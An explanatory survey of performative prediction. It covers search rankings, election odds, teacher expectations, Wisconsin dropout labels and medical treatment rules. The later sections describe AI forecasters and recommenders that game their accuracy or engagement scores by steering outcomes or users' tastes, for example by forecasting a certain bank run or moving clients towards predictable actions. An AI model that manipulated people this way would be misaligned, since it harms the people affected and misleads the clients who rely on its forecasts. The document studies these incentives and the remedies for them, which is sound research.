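This difference also affects their practical advice. They recommend deploying the original model, trained before anyone in the pilot reacted, and using the later pilot data only to estimate how far the population will shift. That gives the tightest guarantee, because each round of retraining could take the model further from the population it will serve. But that model may not be the most accurate. If the pilot school and all the others respond in the same way, with R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, the original model forecasts that 80% of pupils will drop out, but 32% do. A model retrained at the pilot school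 until its forecast stops changing predicts 50%, which is correct at every school.

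## How strongly predictions have changed behaviour in practice

How well retraining works depends on how strongly people react to predictions, which researchers cannot work out from theory alone. Measuring the whole distribution map, which links each model to the data that results from deploying it, would mean deploying every possible model. Researchers usually measure something narrower, such as how much behaviour changes when a search engine reorders its results or a school changes a pupil's risk label. Their results range from large shifts in clicks to effects on graduation that may be zero.

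### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a general measure of a firm's influence. An investigator chooses a population, a list of changes the firm could make to its algorithm, and a behaviour to track. Let z(u) be what person u does now, and z_f(u) what u would do if the firm made change f. The firm's performative power is

P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

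where dist is the distance between the two behaviours and E averages over chance. Suppose a video platform can either promote cookery videos or hide them. If promotion would raise everyone's viewing by half an hour a week and hiding would cut it by an hour, the platform's performative power over cookery viewing is one hour a week.

The figure depends on which changes the investigator lists, and the measured effect of any one change is a lower limit on it. The investigator doesn't need to know the firm's goals or define its market. Hardt and colleagues therefore suggest using the measure in competition cases against digital platforms, whose markets are hard to define.

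A firm's performative power, P, also limits how much it can gain by steering behaviour. A model trained only on existing behaviour has a performative risk at most 4LP above the lowest possible, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in behaviour.

Hardt and colleagues explain where this power comes from with a simple market model in which people change their features to get a better prediction. For example, video makers alter their videos so that a platform will promote them. People make a change only if the gain over their best alternative covers its cost. If promotion is worth €100 to a video maker and the best alternative is worth €70, the platform can induce changes that cost the video maker at most €30. If the alternative were also worth €100, even a monopoly would have no power over the video maker.

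Personalisation increases a firm's power. With one standard for everyone, video makers who already meet it have no reason to change, and those who fall far short give up. A platform that set a separate standard for each maker could push them all as far as they were willing to go.

Competition can remove a firm's power to change its users' behaviour altogether. If two firms offer interchangeable services and people choose whichever has the lower standard, each firm ends up with the lowest standard it can apply without making a loss. If one firm raises its standard, its users switch to the other and don't need to change anything. This result requires perfect substitutes, though, and a video maker with a large following on one platform can't easily take those followers to another. Firms that collude also recover the power of a monopoly.

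### Search rankings and clicks

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The case raised the question of how many clicks a search engine can redirect by moving results around. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this without Google's cooperation, using a browser extension that rearranged results before the user saw them.

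From September 2023 to January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people during their everyday searches, and 45,625 of those clicks were usable. For each search, it chose at random among the original page and six altered versions. Three versions swapped two of the top three ordinary results. The others hid the shopping boxes, hid both the boxes and the advertisements at the top, or hid both and also swapped the first two results. The extension made its changes in about 40 milliseconds, and early testers gave no sign of noticing them.

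On Google, moving the first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Shopping boxes and advertisements took away more:

| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the first result lost |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% |
| Moved down two places | more than 50% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Shopping box and advertisements added | 44% |
| Moved down one place, with box and advertisements added | 66% |

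The last three rows come from searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, which made up only 3.2% of the total.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use these results to estimate Google's power over a rival shopping site. They suppose that 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, and that 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. If the site loses about 53% of those clicks when Google demotes it, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of its traffic. The first two figures are assumptions, so an investigator would have to replace them with the site's own data.

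In every arrangement, whichever result came first received the most clicks on average. If a search engine ranked results by raw clicks, almost any of these orders would therefore produce click data that supported it, which makes them close to performatively stable. Quality still mattered, since Google's original first result received more clicks in first place than the original second or third result did when the extension moved it there.

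The participants were people the researchers had contacted personally, so they may not be typical users. The figures for Microsoft's Bing are based on only about 600 searches. The changes were small and varied from search to search. If Google demoted a good site permanently, some users might learn to look further down the page.

Because the extension chose the order at random, the order must have caused the change in clicks. But the extension moved results without changing any forecast of their relevance, and users may have clicked on the top result because they trusted Google's judgement or because they saw it first. The experiment shows how much influence a prediction can have once a firm turns it into a ranking.

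### Published odds and turnout

Voters can read an election forecast themselves, so it can influence them without any institution acting on it. Many forecasters now publish a candidate's chance of winning, which can look much more decisive than an expected share of the vote. In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, Andrew Gelman (2020) gives the example of a candidate with a forecast vote share of 52% and a standard error of two points, which amounts to an 84% chance of winning.

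Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, argue that such figures can keep people at home. In a standard model of turnout, a person votes if

qB + D > C

where q is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if the preferred candidate wins, D is the value of doing one's civic duty, and C is the cost of voting. A forecast that makes the result look certain lowers q.

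In one experiment with 4,151 Americans, seeing win probabilities made people more certain that the leading candidate would win than seeing expected vote shares did. About one person in ten mistook a probability for a vote share. In a second experiment by the same researchers, participants played a game that simulated elections and charged them for voting. They voted less as the published odds moved away from 50:50, while forecasts of the vote share had no detectable effect. The odds changed behaviour in the game, but friends, campaign workers and news reports also influence people in a real election, and many will have decided whether to vote before they see any odds.

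The claim about real turnout is therefore less secure. The forecaster Nate Silver said that none of the paper's evidence supported its claims. Gelman rejected that criticism but remained unsure whether forecasts could swing an election. Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with a colleague, found that win probabilities made people's beliefs more extreme but had no significant effect on whether they intended to vote, even with 854 people pooled across four studies. The first experiment by Westwood and colleagues found no such effect either, but 93% of its participants said they would vote, which left little room for a difference to show.

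Field evidence is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. However, exit polls record votes already cast, so they leave less doubt about the result than odds published weeks earlier. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *One in a Million*, showed people different polls during the 2010 elections for US state governors. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was, but not whether they voted.

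Even if forecasts lower turnout, they affect the result only if one side loses more votes than the other. Suppose a tenth of voters follow the odds, 5% of these stay at home as a result, and two thirds of those who stay at home are Democrats. The Democratic candidate's margin would then fall by about 0.17 percentage points, which is slightly less than Donald Trump's margin in Michigan in 2016 and far less than his margins in the other states that decided that election.

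A forecast can also change behaviour without affecting the outcome it predicts. On election night in 2018, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Prices on a betting site moved the same way, and US government bond yields rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Traders may have reacted to the forecast, or some may have misread the same early counts. Either way, their trades could not change votes already cast.

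### Teachers' expectations

The best-known experiment on self-fulfilling forecasts appeared in *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, a 1968 book by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson. They tested the pupils of a Californian primary school and told the teachers that the test had identified children who were about to make unusual intellectual progress. They had actually picked the names, about a fifth of the school, at random, so any later difference between these children and the rest had to come from the forecast or from chance.

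By the end of the school year, the named children had gained about 12 IQ points and the others about 8. Most of the difference came from the two youngest grades. The famous result is from the first grade, where the named children gained about 15 points more than their classmates. The four oldest grades showed no reliable difference.

In 2005 the psychologists Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed this study and the decades of research that followed it. They describe a reanalysis by Richard Snow in which the overall advantage disappeared after he removed five of the named children, who had implausible scores. One child's IQ had supposedly risen from 17 to 110. They also discuss a 1984 analysis of 18 similar experiments, in which forecasts had an effect mainly when teachers received them within about two weeks of meeting their pupils, before they knew the children well enough to have better evidence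 than a test.

Other researchers have compared teachers' real expectations with pupils' later results, allowing for earlier grades and test scores. Jussim and Harber estimate that a change of one standard deviation in a teacher's expectation typically changes achievement by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, a teacher who expected 115 from a child who would otherwise score 100 would raise the score to about 102 or 103. With a response this weak, only one forecast can be correct, and the child's next test would make the teacher's mistake obvious.

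Jussim and Harber conclude that teachers' expectations predict results mainly because they are accurate, and that their influence tends to fade over the years rather than build up. They allow that the effects may be much larger for pupils from stigmatised groups, which an average would hide. The experiments with random names give the clearest evidence that a prediction itself can change an outcome, because the forecast contained no information and came with no programme of help. The studies of real expectations are less conclusive, because teachers may notice something about a child that earlier grades do not reflect, and part of the apparent influence would then be accuracy.

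### Risk labels in Wisconsin

Since 2012, Wisconsin has used a Dropout Early Warning System, which predicts whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. It uses more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and race. Schools receive a list with each name marked green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk. The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) was written by students who learned of the system only late in their third year of high school. Any earlier effect on pupils like them must have come through school staff.

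*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they graduated on time. About 97% of the pupils rated low-risk did, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and just under 70% of those at high risk. The system's AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks people, was 0.80, which means that if one pupil who graduated on time and one who did not were picked at random, the system would give the on-time graduate the better forecast 80% of the time.

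The predicted chances of graduating were much too low, and more so for some groups than for others. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, the system predicted a chance of about 35% for White pupils and about 60% for other pupils. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore reach White pupils before others who were equally likely to drop out.

Perdomo and colleagues used the cutoffs between labels to test whether the labels had helped any pupils graduate. A pupil whose predicted chance of graduating was just below about 75.5% was labelled high risk, and one just above it was labelled moderate risk. Pupils very close to this cutoff are otherwise nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would be an effect of the label.

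Among 1,888 pupils near the cutoff between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the estimate for 2,746 pupils was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. But about 17% of moderate-risk pupils don't graduate on time, so an effect of 11.6 points at the higher cutoff would be very large.

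Either way, the label probably doesn't explain why the system's forecasts were 20 to 45 points too low for the pupils described above. It would have to help them several times as much as it seems to help pupils near the cutoff, so poor calibration is the more likely cause. An effect of five points would also do little to limit how accurate a forecast could be. In the earlier example of a school with a cutoff, the risk jumped by 60 points and every possible forecast was wrong by at least 30. With a jump of five points, some forecast would always be within 2.5 points of the outcome.

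This design can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the pupil's circumstances, but it cannot show what staff did in response. It also covers only pupils near the cutoffs, in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. Two earlier trials assigned whole schools to use a warning system or go without one. The larger, with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no change in suspensions or low grades. Those trials tested forecasts, staff training and help together, so even a clear benefit would not have shown that the forecasts caused it.

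Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual forecasts. They trained a second model using only facts about schools and districts, such as size and average income. Of the 11% of pupils it ranked as most at risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% for a model that also used individual records. Many pupils in both groups did not graduate on time, so the researchers argue that help which raised a group's graduation rate by five percentage points would raise the state's rate equally under either model. But the simpler model would miss struggling pupils in successful schools.

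### A treatment rule that makes its forecast look better

A successful warning in Wisconsin makes the forecast less accurate, but a medical forecast can help make itself come true when doctors reserve a treatment for patients with a good outlook. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) consider a cancer centre that has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. Because of the side effects, the centre decides to limit the treatment to patients with a good chance of surviving six months. The model it trains on its records forecasts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the new rule withholds treatment from the patients who benefit most.

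Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 40 of the second survive six months. Without it, only 25 of the second group do. The model correctly learns survival chances of 70% and 40%, and the centre treats only patients whose predicted chance is above 50%.

| | Everyone treated | Only patients above 50% treated |
|---|---|---|
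| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The rule causes 15 deaths, yet the model's AUC rises because the gap between the two groups has widened, which makes survivors easier to separate from non-survivors. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

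A calibration check, which compares the forecast percentages with the outcomes, would detect a problem here because the model forecasts 40% survival for a group in which only 25% survive. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model, the new model will forecast 25%, the rule will still deny those patients radiotherapy, and the check will no longer detect a problem. The model is then stable and its forecasts are correct. The new records include no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so they can't show that treatment would have saved some of those who died.

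van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this is not a freak case. They assume a model that divides patients into two groups, an old policy that treated everyone or no one, and a new policy that treats only one group. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital gives it only to those with the better outlook, the AUC will stay the same or rise. Whether the patients gain or lose depends on the old policy. If the hospital used to treat everyone, some patients lose a treatment that helped them, and if it used to treat no one, some gain one.

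When doctors treat the patients at highest risk, a useful model can appear to become less accurate. If a hospital that had given nobody a preventive drug starts giving it to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drug works, fewer of them have heart attacks, so the model's AUC falls. The hospital might mistake this for a fault and withdraw a model that was saving lives.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model's percentages are right both before and after the hospital starts using it, the new policy has not changed the outcomes. They call such a model useless for decisions. That seems too strong for the cancer centre, which wanted to spare patients the side effects of radiotherapy. If it could treat fewer people and see the same number survive, it would have achieved its aim.

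These theorems and simulations show that accurate models can do harm, but not how often they do. The harm comes partly from the treatment rule. A hospital that stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours would lose the same 15 patients even without a model. To find out whether a model helps, a hospital has to compare patients' outcomes under the old and new rules, ideally in a randomised trial.

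It is hard to count the cases in which a prediction changed the outcome, because a forecast can come true through a doctor's decision even when the outcome would have been the same anyway. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, calls a self-fulfilling prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about. If doctors withdraw life support because a model predicts death, the patient's record will look the same whether or not continued treatment would have saved the patient.

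The lost information can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. ECMO is a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If it improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's records would not show the improvement, because none of them would receive the treatment.

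*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. But those patients may not be typical. Doctors probably had a reason to continue, such as a sign of recovery that the model did not account for, and a model trained on such cases could overestimate other patients' chances.

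## Why rewarding accuracy can reward influence

People who buy forecasts usually want to pay for accuracy. But when a forecast affects its own outcome, a forecaster paid for accuracy can also earn more by making the outcome easier to predict. An AI system trained to minimize its prediction errors can have the same incentive.

### Paying for honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which a forecaster can expect to earn most by reporting honest probabilities. Let S(p, q) be the average payment for a forecast of p when the real chance is q. The rule is strictly proper if

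S(q, q) > S(p, q) for every p other than q

Suppose a weather forecaster believes the chance of rain is 60%, and the client deducts the squared error (p − y)² from the fee, where p is the forecast probability of rain and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. An honest forecast costs the forecaster 0.24 on average, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.40 for a forecast of 100%. Another strictly proper rule pays the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The usual training loss for large language models is the negative of this score.

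Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the client deducted the absolute difference between p and y, the average deduction would be 0.48 for the honest forecast but only 0.40 for a forecast of 100%. The forecaster should then exaggerate, even about rain, which the forecast can't affect.

Most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast has no effect on the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, found this assumption stated outright in a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, which excludes influence by the forecaster and by the client. They also use a standard formula that shows why the assumption matters. The average squared error has two parts:

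(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the real chance. The second part comes from the randomness of the event. It is largest when q is 50% and zero when the event is certain or impossible. A weather forecaster can reduce only the first part, but a forecaster whose forecast affects q can reduce the second part too.

### A false forecast that scores better

Consider a school where teachers put less effort into pupils with poor forecasts, so that the chance of dropping out is

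R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

The only correct forecast is 60%. But it doesn't have the lowest squared error:

| Forecast | Dropout rate that results | Error from a wrong forecast | Error from randomness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The expected squared error is 0.3 − 0.1p, which falls as the forecast p rises. A forecaster rewarded for a low squared error therefore does best by announcing that every pupil will certainly drop out. This forecast is false, because only 80% then drop out, and harmful, because that is 20 more pupils in every hundred than after the correct forecast.

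The correct forecast scores worse than a slightly exaggerated one because the exaggeration adds little error and makes the outcome more predictable. Raising the forecast from 60% to 62% raises the dropout rate to 61%, so the forecast is wrong by one percentage point. That adds 0.0001 to the squared error, while the error from randomness falls by 0.0021. A small exaggeration improves the score because the added error grows with the square of the gap between the forecast and the actual rate, while the reduction in randomness grows roughly in proportion to the change in that rate.

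### How far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no other strictly proper rule avoids this problem. For any such rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function for which that forecast is the only correct one, but a different forecast scores better. This can happen even when people react so weakly that changing the forecast always moves the outcome by less than the change itself. They also showed that such cases are typical. If R is a smooth curve drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a correct one between 0 and 1 is zero.

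A picture of how proper rules work makes this easier to see. Every strictly proper rule corresponds to a bowl-shaped curve G, where G(p) is the average payment for a correct forecast of p. When a forecaster reports p and the real chance is q, the average payment is the height at q of the straight line that touches the bowl at p:

S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p)

A bowl lies above all of its tangent lines, so if q is fixed the forecaster does best with the line that touches the bowl at q, which means reporting q. If the forecast also moves q, the forecaster can do better by moving the outcome towards a higher part of the bowl. Setting the slope of the payment to zero gives the condition for a best-scoring forecast between 0 and 1:

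p − R(p) = R′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p)

The left-hand side is the error in the forecast. R′(p) is how strongly people react to a small change in the forecast, and the last fraction depends only on the payment rule. For squared error, that fraction is p − 0.5, so the forecast is correct only if people don't react to small changes in it or if it is 50%. If raising the forecast makes the event more likely, the forecaster gains by exaggerating away from 50%. If raising it makes the event less likely, the forecaster gains by moving the forecast towards 50%.

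With squared error, the gap between forecast and outcome is therefore at most L|p − 0.5|, where L is the steepest slope of R. In the school example, L is 0.5, so a forecast of 100% could be wrong by at most 25 percentage points, and it is wrong by 20. Oesterheld and colleagues give similar limits for other rules and for more than two outcomes.

They also simulated 948 worlds, each with five possible outcomes and a randomly chosen linear response. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced was 0.10, about the same as if two of the five probabilities were each wrong by seven percentage points. The worlds were random, so this figure is weak evidence about the size of the error in any real case.

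A forecaster may also care which of several correct forecasts comes true, because the bowl cannot be flat and so no strictly proper rule gives the same expected score to every correct forecast. In the earlier example of the bank, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% were all correct, with expected squared errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. But the lowest expected error, 0.054, comes from announcing that a run is certain, which makes the chance of one 94.6%. A newspaper that trained its AI system to find the forecast with the lowest expected squared error would therefore be training it to cause a run.

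### Changing the score

For an event with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found a way to keep the error small. If the bowl is an exponential curve, G(p) = e^(kp), the fraction G′/G″ is 1/k everywhere. A client who knows a limit on how strongly people react can then choose k large enough to make the error as small as they want. With k = 50, the best-scoring forecast in the school example is 62% and the dropout rate is 61%.

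The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. With k = 50, the rule penalizes a small mistake about 4,000 times as heavily when the real chance is 67% as when it is 50%. A human expert might lose millions for a mistake near 67% and a few cents for one near 50%, and an AI system trained with this rule might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

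The exponential rule also rewards a correct forecast more when the forecast probability is higher. In the bank example, it would favour the 90% forecast over the 10% one, while its mirror image, e^(−kp), would favour the 10% forecast. A client who knows which outcome is bad can therefore choose the safer version of the rule, but the forecaster still has a reason to prefer one future to another.

The repair fails when there are three or more possible outcomes, such as a pupil graduating on time, graduating late or dropping out. No proper scoring rule can then make the error arbitrarily small for every possible response of a given strength. When influence is weak, the smallest error the client can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to that influence.

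Boeken and colleagues suggest a different repair, in which the client stops charging the forecaster for randomness. If the school gives the same forecast p to n similar pupils and a share f of them drop out, it can charge the forecaster

(f − p)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1)

The subtraction corrects for random differences between f and the real dropout rate. On average, the penalty equals (R(p) − p)², which is 0.04 for the forecast of 100% and zero for the correct forecast of 60%. The forecaster then gains nothing by making pupils more predictable.

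This method works for any number of groups, as long as each has at least two pupils and a correct forecast exists. It doesn't suit a one-off event such as a run on a particular bank, because you can't estimate how random an event was from a single outcome. Even if the client could apply it there, the method doesn't penalize any correct forecast, so a forecaster would be indifferent between a 10% and a 90% chance of a run.

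### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

To benefit from its influence on the outcome, a forecaster has to take that influence into account, and much ordinary machine training leaves it out. After the system makes a forecast and the outcome is known, the training algorithm adjusts the system to bring its forecast closer to that outcome. The algorithm treats the outcome as fixed, even if a different forecast would have changed it.

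Treutlein and Hudson, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describe this as a "stop-gradient", a programmer's term for an instruction to treat a quantity as fixed when working out how to reduce the error. For squared error, the slope the algorithm follows is then 2(p − R(p)), which is zero only when the forecast is correct. Like repeated retraining, this brings the school's forecast to 60% from any starting point. If the algorithm allowed for the forecast's effect, it would follow the slope of the expected error, which is 0.3 − 0.1p, and would push the forecast up to 100%.

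This kind of training leads to honest forecasts, but it doesn't ensure a good outcome. In the bank example, the forecast can settle at either 10% or 90%, depending on where it starts, and the training involves no comparison of the two. In the school example, the only correct forecast leads to twice as many dropouts as a forecast of 0%. Treutlein and Hudson still consider such training safer than deliberate optimisation, because the system doesn't select outcomes to improve its score.

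The protection is also easy to remove by accident. Suppose a school district tries two forecasting products, one that forecasts 60% and one that forecasts 100%, and renews the contract of whichever had the lower squared error. The second product gets the renewal, with an error of 0.20 against 0.24, although neither company tried to influence anyone. Treutlein and Hudson describe the same problem in machine learning, where developers run many variants of a training method and keep the one with the lowest total error after deployment. Reinforcement learning, which tries actions and repeats those that score well, can also find the forecast with the best score after its effects, because it compares the scores that different forecasts received.

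*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) adds that a system might learn to search for whichever forecast will score best, or that a system trained only on historical data it could not affect might behave unexpectedly once its forecasts can affect outcomes. Such training gives the system no practice at influencing people, but it also never penalises a tendency to do so.

This matters only if people act on the forecasts, and they now have better reason to act on those of AI systems. Ben Wilson (December 2026), in "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results", reported that AI forecasters now tie with professional teams. That comparison doesn't measure what the systems would do to raise their scores if a government or a bank followed their advice.

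### Setting forecasters against each other

One way to weaken a forecaster's interest in the outcome is to divide that interest among many people. Oesterheld and colleagues modeled a prediction market in which each trader has only a small share of the total weight. No trader can gain much by moving the price to change the event, so the market settles close to a correct forecast.

Hudson's method needs only two forecasters and applies when a client uses forecasts to choose an action. For example, a hospital might give extra care to intensive-care patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, so no forecast can be correct. The forecast with the best score is exactly 70%, which doesn't trigger the extra care, so nine out of ten of these patients die.

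The hospital could instead ask for a conditional forecast, with one figure for each action, and choose the action with the lower risk. An honest forecaster reports a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. The hospital gives the care, and the average squared error is 0.16. A dishonest forecaster also reports 90% without extra care, but claims that the care would raise the risk to 95%. The hospital withholds it, and the average squared error is 0.09. Nobody finds out that the 95% is false, because no patient receives the extra care.

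Hudson's joint scoring rule gives each forecaster a reward equal to its own score minus its rival's. If both forecast honestly, both get zero. Steering the hospital towards a more predictable action doesn't help, because it improves both scores equally. A forecaster can gain only by being more accurate than its rival about whatever the hospital does.

The hospital also needs a rule for handling disagreement. Under one rule, it uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action. If both forecasters claim that extra care leads to a 95% risk, either one can win by switching to the honest figure of 20%. The hospital then gives the care, and the honest forecaster beats the other by 0.56. If both falsely claim that patients would do well without extra care, either one can again win by switching to the truth, because the hospital still believes the other forecast and withholds the care.

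Hudson proved that honest forecasting is an equilibrium under this arrangement, meaning that neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecast. Hudson also proved that in every equilibrium the client takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth. The payment rule doesn't depend on which outcomes the client likes. Among rules that don't, only those that set the forecasters against each other in this way can produce Hudson's result, so a client is unlikely to end up with such a rule by chance.

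The theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. The incentive to be honest about actions the client doesn't take is weak, although a very large lie can give the rival a chance to gain. The theorem also covers only the incentive from the score. A forecaster with another interest in the outcome, such as shares in the company that supplies the treatment, may accept a lower score.

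Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A client chose among the actions, favouring those with better forecasts, and training took into account how each forecast affected that choice. Ordinary training produced models that were very accurate about the action the client took, because their forecasts steered the client towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the client's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, which scores each model against a rival, accuracy across all actions and the client's results both kept rising.

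In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer the client. Training two slightly different versions of a model against each other removed the steering faster and more completely than training that didn't account for the forecast's effect. Training a model against an identical copy worked about as well as the latter. These results support the theorem in a setting built to match it, but they don't show that the method would work with large models or real clients.

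### Learners that change their own data

A system that interacts with the same people repeatedly has more ways to make them predictable. A recommender, which chooses the articles or videos a platform shows each user, can learn what users like. It can also change what they like, or drive away those whose choices are hard to predict.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a learning system will exploit such opportunities in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They say an incentive exists if a behaviour would improve the system's score, and call it "hidden" if the system would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training, usually because its training method is based only on immediate results. A developer who doesn't know what keeps an incentive hidden may expose it by changing the training method, even if the goal stays the same.

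In one of two very simple tests, a system predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. A system fails the test if it makes a bad prediction now to get an easier task later.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (betraying the other), but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The system plays against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Training counts only the current round's points, so a system that behaves as intended should always defect.

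Systems with simple training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many systems side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often failed. Systems that accepted lower scores early in exchange for higher scores later were ahead by the time the method compared them, so it copied them, much as the school district renewed the contract for the product that caused more dropouts.

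Even without this selection, another training method, Q-learning, failed the prisoner's dilemma test in three of the five runs shown, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It probably learned a false association. When a system usually cooperates, its previous move was usually cooperative too, so the rewards from that move tend to arrive as it cooperates again. The system can then learn to value cooperation without looking ahead, so restricting it to short-term goals doesn't guarantee short-term behaviour.

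Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Seeing an article on a topic increased a user's interest in that topic, and users who disliked the recommendations came back less often, so any recommender would cause some change. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, typically leaving only one type after a few hundred rounds. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, those trained this way caused more change than the others only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that a system has to be fairly capable before it can exploit its influence on users.

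They proposed context swapping, a remedy that moves each system to a different copy of the environment after every step. A system that sacrifices its own score to make users more predictable then benefits a competitor. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its original level, although systems in some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the simulated news site. Success in a simple test therefore doesn't show that a remedy will work on a platform with many users and many ways to influence them.

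### Recommenders that change people's tastes

Some platforms now train their recommenders with reinforcement learning to keep users engaged over the long term. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that this gives a recommender a direct incentive to change users' tastes. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because the platform has more material to match them or because people with strong tastes click more reliably.

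"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" proposes that before a company releases a new recommender, it should estimate how the recommender would change users' tastes. The company would train a model on records of what it showed people and what they chose. It would then use the model to infer each user's current tastes and predict how they would develop with the new recommender.

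The company would then need to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues define a few changes that seem fairly safe and treat large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define a good change. Their simplest baseline is the user's initial tastes. But people's tastes change anyway, so they add a second baseline, which they call natural preference shifts. This is how a user's tastes would develop if the platform recommended items at random.

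To measure the departure from a baseline, they take the items the user actually chose and ask how much less the user would have valued them with the baseline tastes. A recommender that sells someone on conspiracy videos might score well by the person's new tastes and badly by the old ones. Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender to maximise

engagement + a × (value by initial tastes) + b × (value by natural tastes)

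where a and b set the strength of the two safeguards. They tested this on simulated users, most of whom began with similar tastes. By design, users with certain other tastes made more predictable choices, so a recommender could gain by moving people towards those tastes. With full knowledge of how the users worked, the recommenders had these total scores per user:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes |
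|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with safeguards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender gained the most engagement by pushing users' tastes towards a single point. Users' choices had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The short-term recommender moved tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. The safeguards reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30% and kept users' tastes much closer to both baselines. The higher scores in the last two columns are unsurprising, since the training optimized them directly.

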